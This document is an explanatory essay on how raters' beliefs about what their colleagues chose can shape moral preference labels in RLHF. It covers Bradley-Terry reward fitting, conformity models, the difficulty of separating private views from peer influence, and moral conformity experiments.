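# Moral Judgments That Depend on What Others Chose, and What This Means for Preference Data

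## How moral preference labels become a reward signal

AI companies use human judgments to shape much of their chatbots' behavior. They pay people to compare pairs of answers, fit a statistical model to the choices, and train the chatbot to write answers that score well under that model. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because users bring moral problems to chatbots, many of these comparisons are moral judgments.

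Suppose a user writes that a close friend has admitted to cheating on a nursing exam, and asks whether to report it. Answer A lists considerations on each side and suggests talking to the friend, but doesn't say whether to report her. Answer B advises the user to report the friend if she doesn't come forward herself, because patients could get hurt. A rater (a person who compares or scores AI outputs for a dataset) thinks B is better, but suspects that most of her colleagues would pick A, the more cautious answer. She can choose only one, and the dataset won't record whether her suspicion affected her choice.

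If her suspicion about what others chose affected her label, the label is a socially contingent judgment, meaning it would have been different if she had believed that others chose differently. Her suspicion may be a guess, or it may rest on peer information, which is any information a rater has about how other raters or other people judged or acted.

### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Raters rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Where several raters judged the same outputs, the company combines their labels. It then fits a reward model that predicts which output raters would prefer and can score any output. Finally, it trains the chatbot to produce higher-scoring outputs.

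The first step is to collect the labels. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the company usually hires a vendor, agrees on long written instructions, and receives the labels in weekly batches. Raters may mark how strongly they prefer one answer on a five-point or eight-point scale, though developers have often reduced these ratings to a win or loss before training. An answer can win without being good, because raters only compare it with the other answer shown. The resulting collection of comparisons or scores is called a preference dataset. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against treating it as ground truth, since people's judgments are shaped by the instructions, time pressure and the habits of their own culture.

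A simple way to combine the labels is to keep them all. If 100 raters compare A with B and 55 choose A, the dataset then holds 55 wins for A and 45 for B. But according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), many developers take a majority vote first and discard the split as noise. The dataset then records a 55–45 vote the same way as a unanimous one.

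To turn wins into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that converts a difference in reward between two outputs into a probability that one is preferred:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as rA − rB grows. Only this difference affects the probability, so adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change it. For any observed split, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that A is preferred. If A is preferred 55% of the time, the difference is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

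In practice the reward model is itself a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. During fitting, each comparison adds a penalty equal to −log of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Reducing the total penalty moves the predicted win rates closer to the human ones, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. The reward model also has to score answers that no rater ever saw, so what it learns from the nursing exam can affect how it scores advice about a cheating spouse or a dishonest employer.

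Training the chatbot on these scores can enlarge a small gap. The usual objective rewards high-scoring answers and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behavior. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where a larger β makes the scores affect the probabilities more. Suppose a chatbot gives only answers A and B, and starts out equally likely to give either. With β = 1, the gap of 0.20 moves it to 55% A, the same share as among the raters. With β = 10, it gives A about 88% of the time. Real training never reaches this optimum exactly, but a difference of a few percentage points in the labels can still have a large effect on the chatbot's answers.

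Some developers train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, known as DPO. An answer's implied reward depends on how much more likely the chatbot is to give it than the starting model was, and DPO puts that reward into the Bradley-Terry formula. The data and the formula are the same as with a separate reward model, so DPO offers no protection if the labels depend on what raters believed about each other.

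Preference data no longer comes only from human labels. Lambert puts the 2026 cost of one human comparison at around a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, against less than a cent for a judgment by an AI model. For mathematics and similar tasks, developers can also train on answers that a program checks, but a program cannot check the answer to a moral dilemma. According to Lambert, the leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know how they balance it against AI judgments. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with its collection methods. This secrecy is one reason so much of the evidence on peer influence has to come from other sources.

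### Assumptions behind the formula

Treating the 0.20 as a fact about what raters value requires two assumptions. The first is that each label reflects the rater's own view of the two answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list the beliefs that usually accompany this assumption: every rater has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. They accept this as a fair approximation for many comparisons, especially where one answer is clearly better, but doubt it for value-laden questions, on which people often form a preference on the spot or answer without having one. In tests on two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This figure doesn't measure peer influence, which is a different problem from inconsistency, but it suggests how much a majority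 verdict can depend on which raters' labels a developer accepts as real preferences.

The other assumption is that labels are independent given the item, meaning that once the two answers and their rewards are fixed, knowing one rater's choice doesn't help predict another's. The fitting procedure relies on this when it adds up one penalty per label, because the sum of the labels' log-probabilities equals the log-probability of the whole dataset only if the labels are independent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no effects of individual raters, among the Bradley-Terry assumptions, and notes that practice often violates the assumptions it lists. Lambert mentions one such violation, in which a rater's preferences shift over a long run of examples while the developer treats every label as an independent draw.

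Either assumption can fail without the other. If raters see each other's votes, their labels are not independent, and 100 labels may reflect far fewer than 100 separate opinions. If raters never communicate but all guess that their colleagues are cautious, their labels can pass a check for independence and still all be biased toward A. Suppose 10 of the 55 raters who chose A would have chosen B without that guess. The vote would then have been 45–55, the reward gap would have been −0.20, and training would have pushed the chatbot toward B. The 10 is made up, and the real number depends on the raters' susceptibility, which is how strongly a rater's answer moves with the share of others they believe choose an option.

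More pairwise choices would not settle the matter, because choices pooled across people do not even show how many kinds of rater there are. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that the mix of preferences cannot be recovered from pairwise choices alone, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. For example, a 55% share for one response could come from raters who are all nearly indifferent or from two camps that are each certain. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more broadly that pooled comparisons yield a score that depends partly on how the developer sampled the comparisons, modeled the labels and chose the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference".

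One could object that raters have no "own view" independent of their social setting. Lambert reports that a minority of economists hold something close to this: people have preferences about each other's preferences, so any measured preference depends on a social setting. If that is right, as it may well be, recording the setting is more important. A dataset collected among raters who expect caution from their colleagues would describe that setting, and a developer would need a reason to apply it to users in a different one.

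Whether the rater's guess about her colleagues spoils her label also depends on what the company asked. Coyne contrasts an instruction to evaluate whether an output is offensive with the question whether "most people would find this offensive". The second is about other people, so a rater who uses her guess is answering it properly. Many real instructions don't specify which standard the rater should apply. OpenAI told the raters for its InstructGPT model to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a rater could read this as asking her to apply company policy, her own understanding of those words, or the community's standards. Two raters who agree on everything about the nursing exam could give different labels because they read the instruction differently.

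### Norms, beliefs and reasons to conform

Psychologists have separate terms for the things that a rater may be mixing together. For example, a driver returns to a parking garage and finds a handbill under the windshield wiper, with no trash can in sight. The driver's first-order judgment is what the driver personally thinks is right or wrong, such as that dropping the handbill would be wrong. The driver's second-order belief is what the driver thinks other people judge to be right or wrong, perhaps that most drivers see no harm in dropping it. A descriptive norm is what people commonly do, or what others believe they do. A floor covered in handbills suggests that people here drop them. An injunctive norm is what people commonly approve of, or what others believe they approve of, which for litter is taking it with you.

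Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, set up this situation with 139 visitors to a hospital garage. 41% of drivers dropped the handbill when the researchers had covered the floor in litter, compared with 11% when they had cleaned it. The gap widened to 54% against 6% when a passerby working for the researchers drew attention to the state of the floor by dropping a handbill in view of the driver. General disapproval of littering was presumably the same throughout the study, so the difference came from the descriptive norm rather than the injunctive norm. However, the researchers recorded what drivers did, not whether they thought it was wrong. A rater's label is a judgment about what is better, and such judgments may change less than behavior does, or more.

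Second-order beliefs can be badly wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. This is called pluralistic ignorance, and it could easily arise in a rater pool, a group of raters whom a company recruits and instructs together and whose labels it combines. For raters, doing and approving are nearly the same act, because a click on A is supposed to mean that A is better. But if many raters privately prefer B and click A to be safe, the pool's descriptive norm is caution while its injunctive norm, in the sense of what raters really approve of, is not, and anyone who saw only the clicks would get the injunctive norm wrong.

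(The vocabulary varies between fields. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, use "first-order belief" for what a person expects others to do, which is a belief about a descriptive norm and not a first-order judgment.)

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of influence that could lead the rater to go along with her colleagues. Informational influence leads people to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". The rater may reason that her colleagues have seen more of these cases, or that so many people are unlikely to be wrong about what helps a user. Normative influence leads people to meet others' expectations. She may not want to look careless or odd to a supervisor, and if a platform screens raters by their agreement with others, she may not want to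 lose the work.

These reasons can produce the same label even when the raters hold different beliefs. A rater who treats her colleagues' views as evidence may change her mind and sincerely click A, though her label then no longer counts as a separate opinion. A rater who wants to fit in may click A while still believing that B is better.

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the reasons with 101 psychology students and a task borrowed from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Each student matched a line to one of three others, an easy job, after seeing or hearing other participants give answers that the experimenters controlled. On 24 of 36 rounds those answers were unanimous and wrong. Students who sat face to face with the others gave the same wrong answer 7.08 times on average, compared with 5.92 times for students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. In another version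 with partitions, the experimenters promised theater tickets to the five most accurate groups, and errors rose to 12.47. The prize seems to have reduced accuracy by making the students feel like members of a team. Seven of the 15 students in that version mentioned a sense of obligation to the others, and none did in the comparison group. When students wrote down an answer before seeing anyone else's, errors fell below two, with or without partitions.

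A rater alone at a screen is closer to the student behind the partition, but she may also belong to a team with a shared target. The comparison is limited because lines have measurable lengths and the students could see the right answer for themselves. It is less clear what a colleague's opinion about a moral dilemma would be evidence of. The 5.92 errors are also not a clean measure of informational influence, because some students did not realize they were anonymous.

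A company that trains on moral comparisons needs to know what a preference dataset measures when raters' judgments depend on what they believe others chose. It also needs to decide whether to hide peer information from raters or give them all the same information, and how to combine labels from raters with different beliefs about their peers. Most of the relevant experiments come from moral psychology, not working annotation pipelines, so every answer depends partly on how well the results apply to paid raters comparing AI outputs.

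## What a label measures when it depends on beliefs about others

If the rater in the nursing-exam example chose A partly because she expected her colleagues to choose it, her label mixes her own view of the two answers with her belief about theirs. A simple formula shows how much this can matter. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in the examples are invented:

logit P(choose A) = u + λ · logit(q)

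The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so logit(0.55) is again about 0.20. In the formula, u is the rater's private leaning toward A, q is the share of other raters she believes choose A, and λ is her susceptibility. If she believes the others are evenly split, logit(q) is zero and only u affects her choice. The formula therefore treats a rater who never thinks about the others as if she believed they were evenly split, which is a simplifying assumption.

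A rater who has no leaning of her own and believes that 80% of her colleagues choose A will pick A half the time if λ = 0, 67% of the time if λ = 0.5, and 80% of the time if λ = 1.

Suppose that 55% of raters would choose A if they thought their colleagues were evenly split, and that λ is 0.5. If they all believe that 80% of the others choose A, the formula gives log odds of 0.20 + 0.5 × 1.39 = 0.89, and about 71% of the labels go to A. If they all believe that only 20% choose A, the log odds are −0.49, and about 38% of the labels go to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these log odds are the reward gap between the two answers. The same raters with the same private views would produce a gap of 0.89 in favor of A or 0.49 in favor of B, depending on what they believe about each other.

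Beliefs about peers shift the labels less when most raters privately favor the same option. If 95% privately favor A, the same two beliefs give 97% and 90%. *Identification of Social Interactions* (Blume, Brock and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways to read formulas of this kind: either each person's preference varies at random from one choice to the next, or each person has a fixed preference that differs from other people's. On the second reading, a belief about colleagues changes the labels only of raters who were nearly indifferent. For a given λ, beliefs about peers therefore distort labels most on contested moral comparisons, where a developer most needs to know what people think.

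### Where the formula comes from and where it fails

The formula is related to an economic model in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001), which combines a person's private reasons for an option with a desire to conform to what they expect others to choose. A similar formula can also describe a rater who cares only about being right. In Bayesian reasoning, independent pieces of evidence add up in log odds, so a colleague's vote for A adds a fixed amount to the rater's log odds for A.

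Both motives lead to similar formulas, so λ doesn't show why a rater moved. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias in risky decision making* presents a model built for people who learn from others' choices, but notes that the model may also cover people who yield to social pressure, because it only describes how the probabilities of choices change.

The Bayesian version also exposes a weakness of using the share q, which treats 4 out of 5 the same as 16 out of 20. Eguíluz, Masuda and Fernández-Gracia (2015), in *Bayesian Decision Making in Human Collectives with Binary Choices*, reanalyzed experiments in which people answered two-option factual questions, first alone and then after seeing how many earlier participants had given each answer. A given share had more influence when it came from more people, although the effect seemed to level off.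 Each extra answer on one side multiplied the odds of choosing that side by about 1.33 in one dataset and about 1.15 in the other. So the same rater's λ can change with the number of people whose answers they have seen. It should be smaller when they have heard from two colleagues than when they have seen a tally of 50.

What a label measures also depends on who the others are. In *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, Volpe (2026) allows a separate strength of influence for each pair of groups. Using data from Tennessee primary schools, he finds that boys and girls conform much more to classmates of their own gender. The model also allows negative influence, where people choose an option partly because another group avoids it. A rater might follow colleagues with her own background and discount, or even react against, the rest of the pool, and a single λ would average over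 these differences.

### One label, several explanations

A developer who sees that 71% of labels went to A would like to work backward to the private share. The label alone doesn't allow it. All of these combinations produce the same data:

| Susceptibility (λ) | Share believed to choose A | Private share for A | Labels for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 71% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 55% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 45% | 71% |
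| 0.5 | 20% | 83% | 71% |

In the third row, most raters privately prefer B. In the last row, a large majority privately prefer A but think they are in the minority, so they choose A less often than they otherwise would. Collecting 10,000 labels instead of 100 would give a more precise estimate of the 71% but would not separate u from λ · logit(q), because the labels depend only on the sum of the two terms.

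According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the available datasets typically contain the prompt, the candidate responses and a mark for the preferred one. These records contain no information about q. Blume and colleagues argue more generally that, without assumptions about people's beliefs, a model with social influence can fit any observed pattern of choices, except choices that would be bad for the person whatever others did.

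Asking raters for q would help, but one comparison would still leave one equation with two unknowns, the raters' private leanings and λ. Suppose the developer had two pools with the same private leanings and the same λ, one believing that 80% choose A and the other that 20% do. Then 71% of the first pool's labels and 38% of the second's would favor A. The log odds of the labels differ by 1.39 and the log odds of the beliefs differ by 2.77. Dividing the first difference by the second gives λ = 0.5.

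The condition that the pools have the same private leanings may not hold, because pools that hold different beliefs about their colleagues probably differ in other ways too, such as the vendor's training or the examples in the instructions. Blume and colleagues prove that if groups can differ in unobserved ways without restriction, a model with no social influence fits as well as one with strong influence, because the group differences can account for the whole apparent effect. Estimating λ therefore requires varying peer information at random.

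Volpe shows that using the actual vote as a stand-in for what raters believed about it generally gives badly biased estimates when groups are small, however many groups there are, because the average choice of a few people is a noisy measure of what they expected. Volpe's correction is to split each group at random and use the average choice in one half as an instrument for the average in the other, a standard statistical remedy for noisy measurements. This assumes that people's expectations are right on average, which would be false if, for example, raters all wrongly believed that their colleagues were cautious.

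Labels can also depend on beliefs about things other than peers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports that people's beliefs about the capabilities of the AI agent being trained significantly affected which behavior they preferred, and that simple interventions changed those beliefs. This is a useful precedent because it shows an unrecorded belief changing preference labels in RLHF, though the belief is about the AI and not other raters.

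Even a perfect estimate of u would need to be interpreted with some care, because the formula assumes that a private leaning exists, and Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that one does for many value-laden questions.

### When raters are right about each other

So far the raters' beliefs could be anything. Economists usually close such models by assuming that beliefs are correct, so that the share people expect is the share that occurs. For raters this might be roughly true if they could see a running tally, or had worked together long enough to know each other's habits. Putting the actual share p in place of q gives

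logit p = u + λ · logit p, and therefore logit p = u / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.5, the private leaning doubles from 0.20 to 0.40, and a private share of 55% becomes about 60%. With λ = 0.9, the leaning grows tenfold to 2.00, and the share becomes about 88%. The leaning grows because each rater leans slightly toward A, expects the others to do so too, and adds the leaning she expects from them to her own.

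For λ between 0 and 1, correct beliefs about others' choices can exaggerate the private majority but can't reverse it. Mistaken beliefs can reverse it, as in the pool that went from 55% to 38%. If raters' beliefs are correct, a developer can therefore tell which answer most of them privately prefer, but training on the size of the majority is still a problem. An 88% share could come from raters who mostly prefer A and aren't influenced by each other, or from raters who are almost evenly divided and highly susceptible to influence.

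At λ = 1 the formula divides by zero, and no share short of unanimity is self-consistent unless the private leaning is exactly zero, in which case any share is. If raters work in rounds, each seeing the previous round's result, and the first round gives A 55%, then every later round adds 0.20 to the log odds. A's share rises to 60% in the second round, 65% in the third, 88% by the tenth and 98% by the twentieth.

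When λ is above 1, the raters' starting belief can decide which answer wins. With λ = 1.5 and the same 55% private share, the tipping point is about 40%. If raters begin by believing that 45% of their colleagues choose A, the share choosing A climbs toward 100%. If they begin at 35%, it falls toward zero, and the raters end up unanimously choosing the other answer even though most of them privately prefer A.

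Researchers who study cultural change use almost the same formula, without the private leaning. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* describes people who copy one of two customs according to how common each is, with an exponent that corresponds to λ. When the exponent is 1, the customs keep their shares indefinitely, but at 1.1 the more common custom eventually takes over entirely. Researchers in this field count only values above 1 as conformity, so they would not call a rater with λ = 0.5 a conformist, even though she moves the label share from 55% to 71%.

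Complete unanimity is partly an artifact of the formula, in which the influence of others grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1. In Brock and Durlauf's version, that influence is limited. As Blume and colleagues summarize the result, there is one self-consistent outcome below a critical strength of influence, and there can be three above it if private reasons aren't too strong. With a private share of 55% and a strength of 1.5, this version has stable outcomes at about 95% and 10%, and the tipping point is again near 40%. The exact numbers depend on the formula, but in both versions the labels of a strongly susceptible pool can depend more on what its members first believed about others' choices than on their own views.

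### What the rater is there to contribute

Whether a contingent label is bad depends on what the rater was supposed to contribute. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgment, providing evidence, and exercising authority.

A rater who extends the designers' judgment answers as the designers would if they had the time. Coyne places InstructGPT's raters in this category. OpenAI's researchers said that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. For such a rater, a colleague's view is useful if the colleague understands the designers better than she does. If everyone in the nursing-exam pool picks A because the designers want cautious answers, their agreement is not a problem. The danger is that raters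 copy each other's guesses about the designers. The developer can detect this by comparing the raters' labels with the designers' own answers to a sample of items, and Coyne notes that the designers have no reason to avoid overruling a rater who got an item wrong.

Raters may instead provide evidence. If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, Coyne thinks that raters should have relevant expertise and that a majority verdict can be defensible. A label that tracks other people's views may then be more accurate than the rater's unaided opinion, but it adds less information to the combined labels.

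If the evidence is about what a community believes, Coyne describes two ways a rater can supply it. She may be good at detecting community opinion, in which case the developer wants her to report q without letting her own leaning affect it. Or she may be one member of a representative sample, in which case the developer wants u, and any adjustment toward the others biases the poll. In the running example, a representative pool with a private share of 55% would report 71% because its members wrongly believed that the answer was 80%. The result would be wrong both as a poll and as a forecast. Developers therefore need to choose one task and tell raters which it is. If some raters report their own opinion and others estimate the community's, the resulting number is hard to interpret as either a poll or a forecast.

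When raters are treated as an authority, their labels count because of who gave them. Coyne compares the pool of raters to a "mini-legislature", a randomly chosen and representative group whose decisions bind the developer even when the developer disagrees. An example is jury learning, in which a developer decides which groups' raters determine a classifier's verdicts, and in what proportions. Legislators talk to each other and change their minds, so a vote can be legitimate even if it would have been different had others voted differently. But a representative who votes for A because she fears losing her job, or because she has misjudged what others want, isn't representing anyone. Coyne argues that a developer who selects raters who agree with the designers, or overrules raters when they deviate, undermines the independence that gives raters authority. A similar objection seems to apply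 to selecting raters who agree with each other.

People disagree about which role suits a moral question. Coyne would use evidence where an independent or community standard exists, and extension or authority where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter. The question of whether to report a friend who cheated on a nursing exam could belong in any of these categories, depending on one's view of ethics. Companies also mix the roles. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as relying on evidence, since the company let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd". But the company also kept a channel for discussing hard cases with raters, which diluted their judgments with its own.

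Unclear instructions may even create susceptibility. If a rater takes "better" to mean what most people would consider better, a high λ reflects how she read the task rather than a tendency to conform.

### Learning from colleagues and counting them twice

Suppose the company does want evidence, and that the rater favors B but learns that 70 of her 99 colleagues chose A. The best argument for changing her mind comes from the Condorcet jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows. List and Pettit (2003) point out in *An Epistemic Free-Riding Problem?* that someone who understands this and is in the minority should side with the majority.

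Many philosophers think there is something wrong with relying on another person's word about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* call them pessimists, as opposed to optimists, who think it no more problematic than relying on someone's word about anything else. Hills's *Moral Testimony* (2013) discusses several possible grounds for pessimism, including that there may be no moral knowledge to pass on, and that people should aim to understand why an act is wrong rather than just learn that it is. Fileva's *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance* (2022) defends a moderate pessimism but argues that the main existing explanations of pessimism all fail, including the one based on understanding.

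*Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, by Lee, Robson and Sinclair, explores the view that may fit a rater best. On this view, it is never reasonable to form a moral judgment on someone else's word, but it is sometimes reasonable to revise one. A rater who has read both answers already has a judgment. Learning that most of her colleagues preferred the other answer doesn't tell her why it is better, but it may suggest that she misread an answer, or was tired after two hundred comparisons, and should look again. The objection about understanding also has less force for labels. It may be a good reason for the rater to think for herself, but a company that wants accurate labels could accept a correct one from a rater who doesn't fully understand why it is correct.

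This argument is reasonable, but it depends on conditions that a rater may not meet, one of which is that the raters are judging the same thing. *Collective decision-making by rational agents with differing preferences* models a person who has some private information and has seen one other person choose. She should give the other's choice full weight relative to her own information if their preferences are identical, and none if their preferences are unrelated. Between these extremes, the weight is small when her own information is good and approaches the correlation between their preferences when her information is poor. A rater who is unsure how a hospital would handle the cheating may therefore learn something from her colleagues' choices. But if she knows the facts and simply values loyalty less than they do, the model gives her little reason to change her judgment.

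She also needs actual information about the others. The rater in the nursing-exam example only suspects what colleagues think, without testimony from them, and that suspicion is at most as reliable as whatever it is based on.

Learning from colleagues can improve each rater's judgment but make the combined verdict worse. Skipper, in *Wise Groups and Humble Persons*, imagines two quiz teams of 99, each with a captain who is right 80% of the time and 98 members who are right 60% of the time. Everyone sees the captain's answer before voting. On one team, the members sensibly trust the captain and copy the answer, so all 99 votes reflect one person's judgment and the team is right 80% of the time. On the other, the members ignore the captain's answer and vote on their own judgment. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, even though each member's opinion is less well founded than on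 the first team.

Something similar happens without a captain. List and Pettit consider a group whose members honestly tell each other their private judgments and then vote. Each sees which side has the majority and joins it, so the vote is unanimous. The verdict is as accurate as the original majority, because it counts every private judgment once. But the size of the majority no longer shows how strong the support is.

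This loss is serious for preference data. Suppose 100 raters, each right 60% of the time, split 55–45 in favor of answer A before talking. If both answers were equally likely to be better at the start, the odds that A is better are now 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1. After talking, the raters vote 100–0 for A. A developer who treated those labels as independent would put the odds at 1.5 to the power of 100, which is more than a hundred million billion to 1. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict would lose nothing, but one who fits the Bradley-Terry model to the 100–0 split would find that no finite reward gap is large enough, because the model would have to predict A with certainty.

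Skipper's remedy is for people to believe whatever the total evidence supports but to vote for their own initial judgment. Voting this way isn't always better. If the captain is right 90% of the time and the members only 55%, a team that copies the captain is right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for a team that votes independently. And if 100 voters who are right 55% of the time are divided into pairs, each with its own adviser who is right 90% of the time, following the advisers raises the majority's accuracy from about 82% to 99.9%. The harm comes from many people absorbing the same opinion. Skipper's rule is to set aside other people's views only when the loss of independence outweighs the gain in accuracy. A company would have to know a good deal about its raters to apply the rule, and for moral questions it usually has no answer key for checking who is reliable.

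Keeping raters apart doesn't guarantee that evidence is counted only once. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2022) show in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds* that a vote gives too much weight to evidence that many voters share, even before they discuss it. If every rater read the same page of instructions about professional misconduct, 100 separate labels may still rest largely on that page. Their model suggests that discussion usually makes the majority more accurate, partly by reducing this overcounting, but they identify five kinds of exception in which discussion makes the overcounting worse. Their earlier review, *Jury Theorems* (2016), describes a basic tension between voters' independence and their competence.

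The double-counting objection is therefore strongest when a company wants evidence about facts and treats labels as separate observations. It is much weaker when raters exercise authority. A representative still has only one vote after a colleague persuades them, so nobody's vote counts twice. The objection also doesn't apply to raters who have only guessed at each other's views, because a shared wrong guess biases their labels without copying anyone's opinion.

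## Experiments that show people how others judged

Moral psychologists have run roughly the kind of experiment needed to estimate a rater's susceptibility (λ). Without any conversation, randomly chosen participants see how other people judged a moral case, usually only as a count or a percentage. The researchers then compare these participants' answers with those of participants who saw different figures or none.

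### Counts of earlier verdicts

Fedorov (2024), in *An Experimental Analysis of Moral Conformity*, counts a 2017 experiment among the first to test whether online information about other people's views affects moral judgments. Researchers at Duke University recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them ten cents each. One group of 302 people read about a family that eats its dead pet dog, and another 290 people read about passengers in a sinking lifeboat who sacrifice an overweight, injured passenger. Everyone rated the act from 0 (completely morally acceptable) to 10 (completely morally condemnable).

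In each case, one group read only the story. A second group also read that 58 earlier participants had rated eating the dog morally condemnable, and a third read that 58 had rated it acceptable. For the lifeboat story, the number was 65. These were true counts from an earlier experiment, so the researchers could give opposite impressions without lying.

People who read that others condemned the dog case gave it an average rating of 7.09, while those who read that others accepted it gave it 5.80. For the lifeboat case, the averages were 6.08 and 4.82. People who saw no count gave averages of 6.26 for the dog and 5.43 for the lifeboat, and neither count reliably moved ratings away from that baseline in either case.

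The failure to detect a difference from baseline is weak evidence that counts have no effect. The two opposed groups were about 1.3 points apart, but each was only 0.5 to 0.8 points from the baseline group, which fell between them. With about 100 people per group and a standard deviation of about 3, a shift of half a point would be hard to distinguish from chance. The experiment is therefore imprecise on the comparison that would matter most to a developer deciding whether to show raters anything at all.

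The participants also weren't told how many people took the earlier survey, so 58 people could have been nearly all of them or a small fraction. The researchers chose to show counts without a total because this resembles social media, where users see how many people liked a post but not how many read it and moved on. Nobody can calculate λ from these results, because the participants never learned a share (q).

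In a second study, the researchers added reasons to the counts. About 1,000 new participants rated the same two cases, and most saw a count with a typical comment. In the lifeboat case, the emotional comment against the passengers called them barbaric and the act a horrible murder. The rational comment said that they had no right to judge who gets thrown off, and that taking a life is never okay.

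The researchers measured how far each rating moved from the baseline average toward the verdict the participant had read about. Ratings moved by 1.09 points for the dog and 0.86 for the lifeboat when the comments were rational, but by only 0.27 and 0.08 when they were emotional. Nobody in this study saw a count without a comment, so it is unclear whether the rational comments increased the count's influence or the emotional ones reduced it. In the earlier study, counts alone had moved ratings by about 0.6 points on average, which is between the results for rational and emotional comments. This suggests that both may have happened, though the samples and the counts were different.

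Some of the effect of the rational comments may not be social influence. A rater who reads a colleague's reason may change her label because the reason is good, and might have done the same if she had thought of it herself. Her label is then not a socially contingent judgment. If a developer lets raters read each other's written justifications, it will be hard to separate the effect of good reasons from social influence.

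The researchers thought people changed their judgments more likely because of informational influence than because they wanted to fit in. Participants had no contact with earlier participants and could expect no reaction from them, and the cases were hard enough that other people's verdicts could seem like evidence. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it.

### Do people follow some majorities more than others?

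In a typical trolley dilemma, people decide whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several. The consequentialist answer is yes, based on the act's outcome, while the deontological answer is no, based on a principle such as the rule against killing.

Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, asked people to choose between a consequentialist and a deontological answer in a series of dilemmas. Next to each dilemma, some participants saw invented percentages showing that most earlier participants had chosen one answer or the other, while others saw no percentages. In both studies, people conformed strongly to deontological majorities but very little to consequentialist ones.

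Bostyn and Roets explain this by reputation. In models of partner choice, people decide whom to cooperate with, so everyone has a reason to seem trustworthy. Someone who refuses to kill on principle may look like a safer partner than someone who would kill to save more lives. On this account, people are less willing to appear consequentialist than deontological, so a consequentialist majority has less effect on them. If raters behaved the same way, they would readily follow their colleagues toward an answer that makes them look principled but hardly at all toward one that makes them look calculating, and a single λ would describe neither case well.

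However, Bostyn and Roets recorded answers only after participants had seen the percentages, so they couldn't observe anyone changing their answer. In *Applying the Advice Taking Paradigm to Moral Cognition Research*, Hennig and Rebholz (2022) tried to observe such changes in British adults, using the same ten dilemmas. Participants answered, saw a fake percentage, and answered again. Hennig and Rebholz also repeated the original experiment for comparison. They summarize the results in a conference abstract, *Applying an Advice Taking Approach to Moral Cognition Research*.

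The repeat of the original experiment, with 242 people, found the same asymmetry. But in the version with initial answers, with 483 people, both kinds of majority influenced the final answers when the analysis included the initial ones. One possible reason is that including the initial answers removes much of the noise, which makes a weaker effect of consequentialist majorities easier to detect. Committing to an answer first might also change how people respond to a percentage. This evidence deserves less weight than a full paper because the abstract gives few details and the conference program marks the talk as withdrawn.

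Fedorov suspected that the design had produced the asymmetry. Bostyn and Roets showed each participant ten dilemmas in a row with the same kind of majority, which might have made people suspicious when the majorities were consequentialist. Their first sample was also small and mostly female (75 of 91 people), and women tend to give more deontological answers than men. To test this, Fedorov ran two experiments with a total of 202 Russian volunteers, each of whom answered 18 dilemmas. On 12 of them, participants in the two experimental groups saw a majority of 75% to 85%, always in the same direction. On the other six, they saw nearly even splits, which made the majorities less conspicuous.

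The asymmetry was reversed. In the combined data, people who saw a consequentialist majority gave about 1.08 more consequentialist answers out of 12 than people who saw no percentages. Those who saw a deontological majority gave 0.31 fewer, a difference not distinguishable from zero. Fedorov had expected both majorities to shift answers, and suggested that the choice of dilemmas was responsible. The typical participant gave a consequentialist answer to only four of the 12, which left less room for a shift toward deontological answers. This can't explain Bostyn and Roets's original result unless most people in their studies already leaned toward consequentialist answers.

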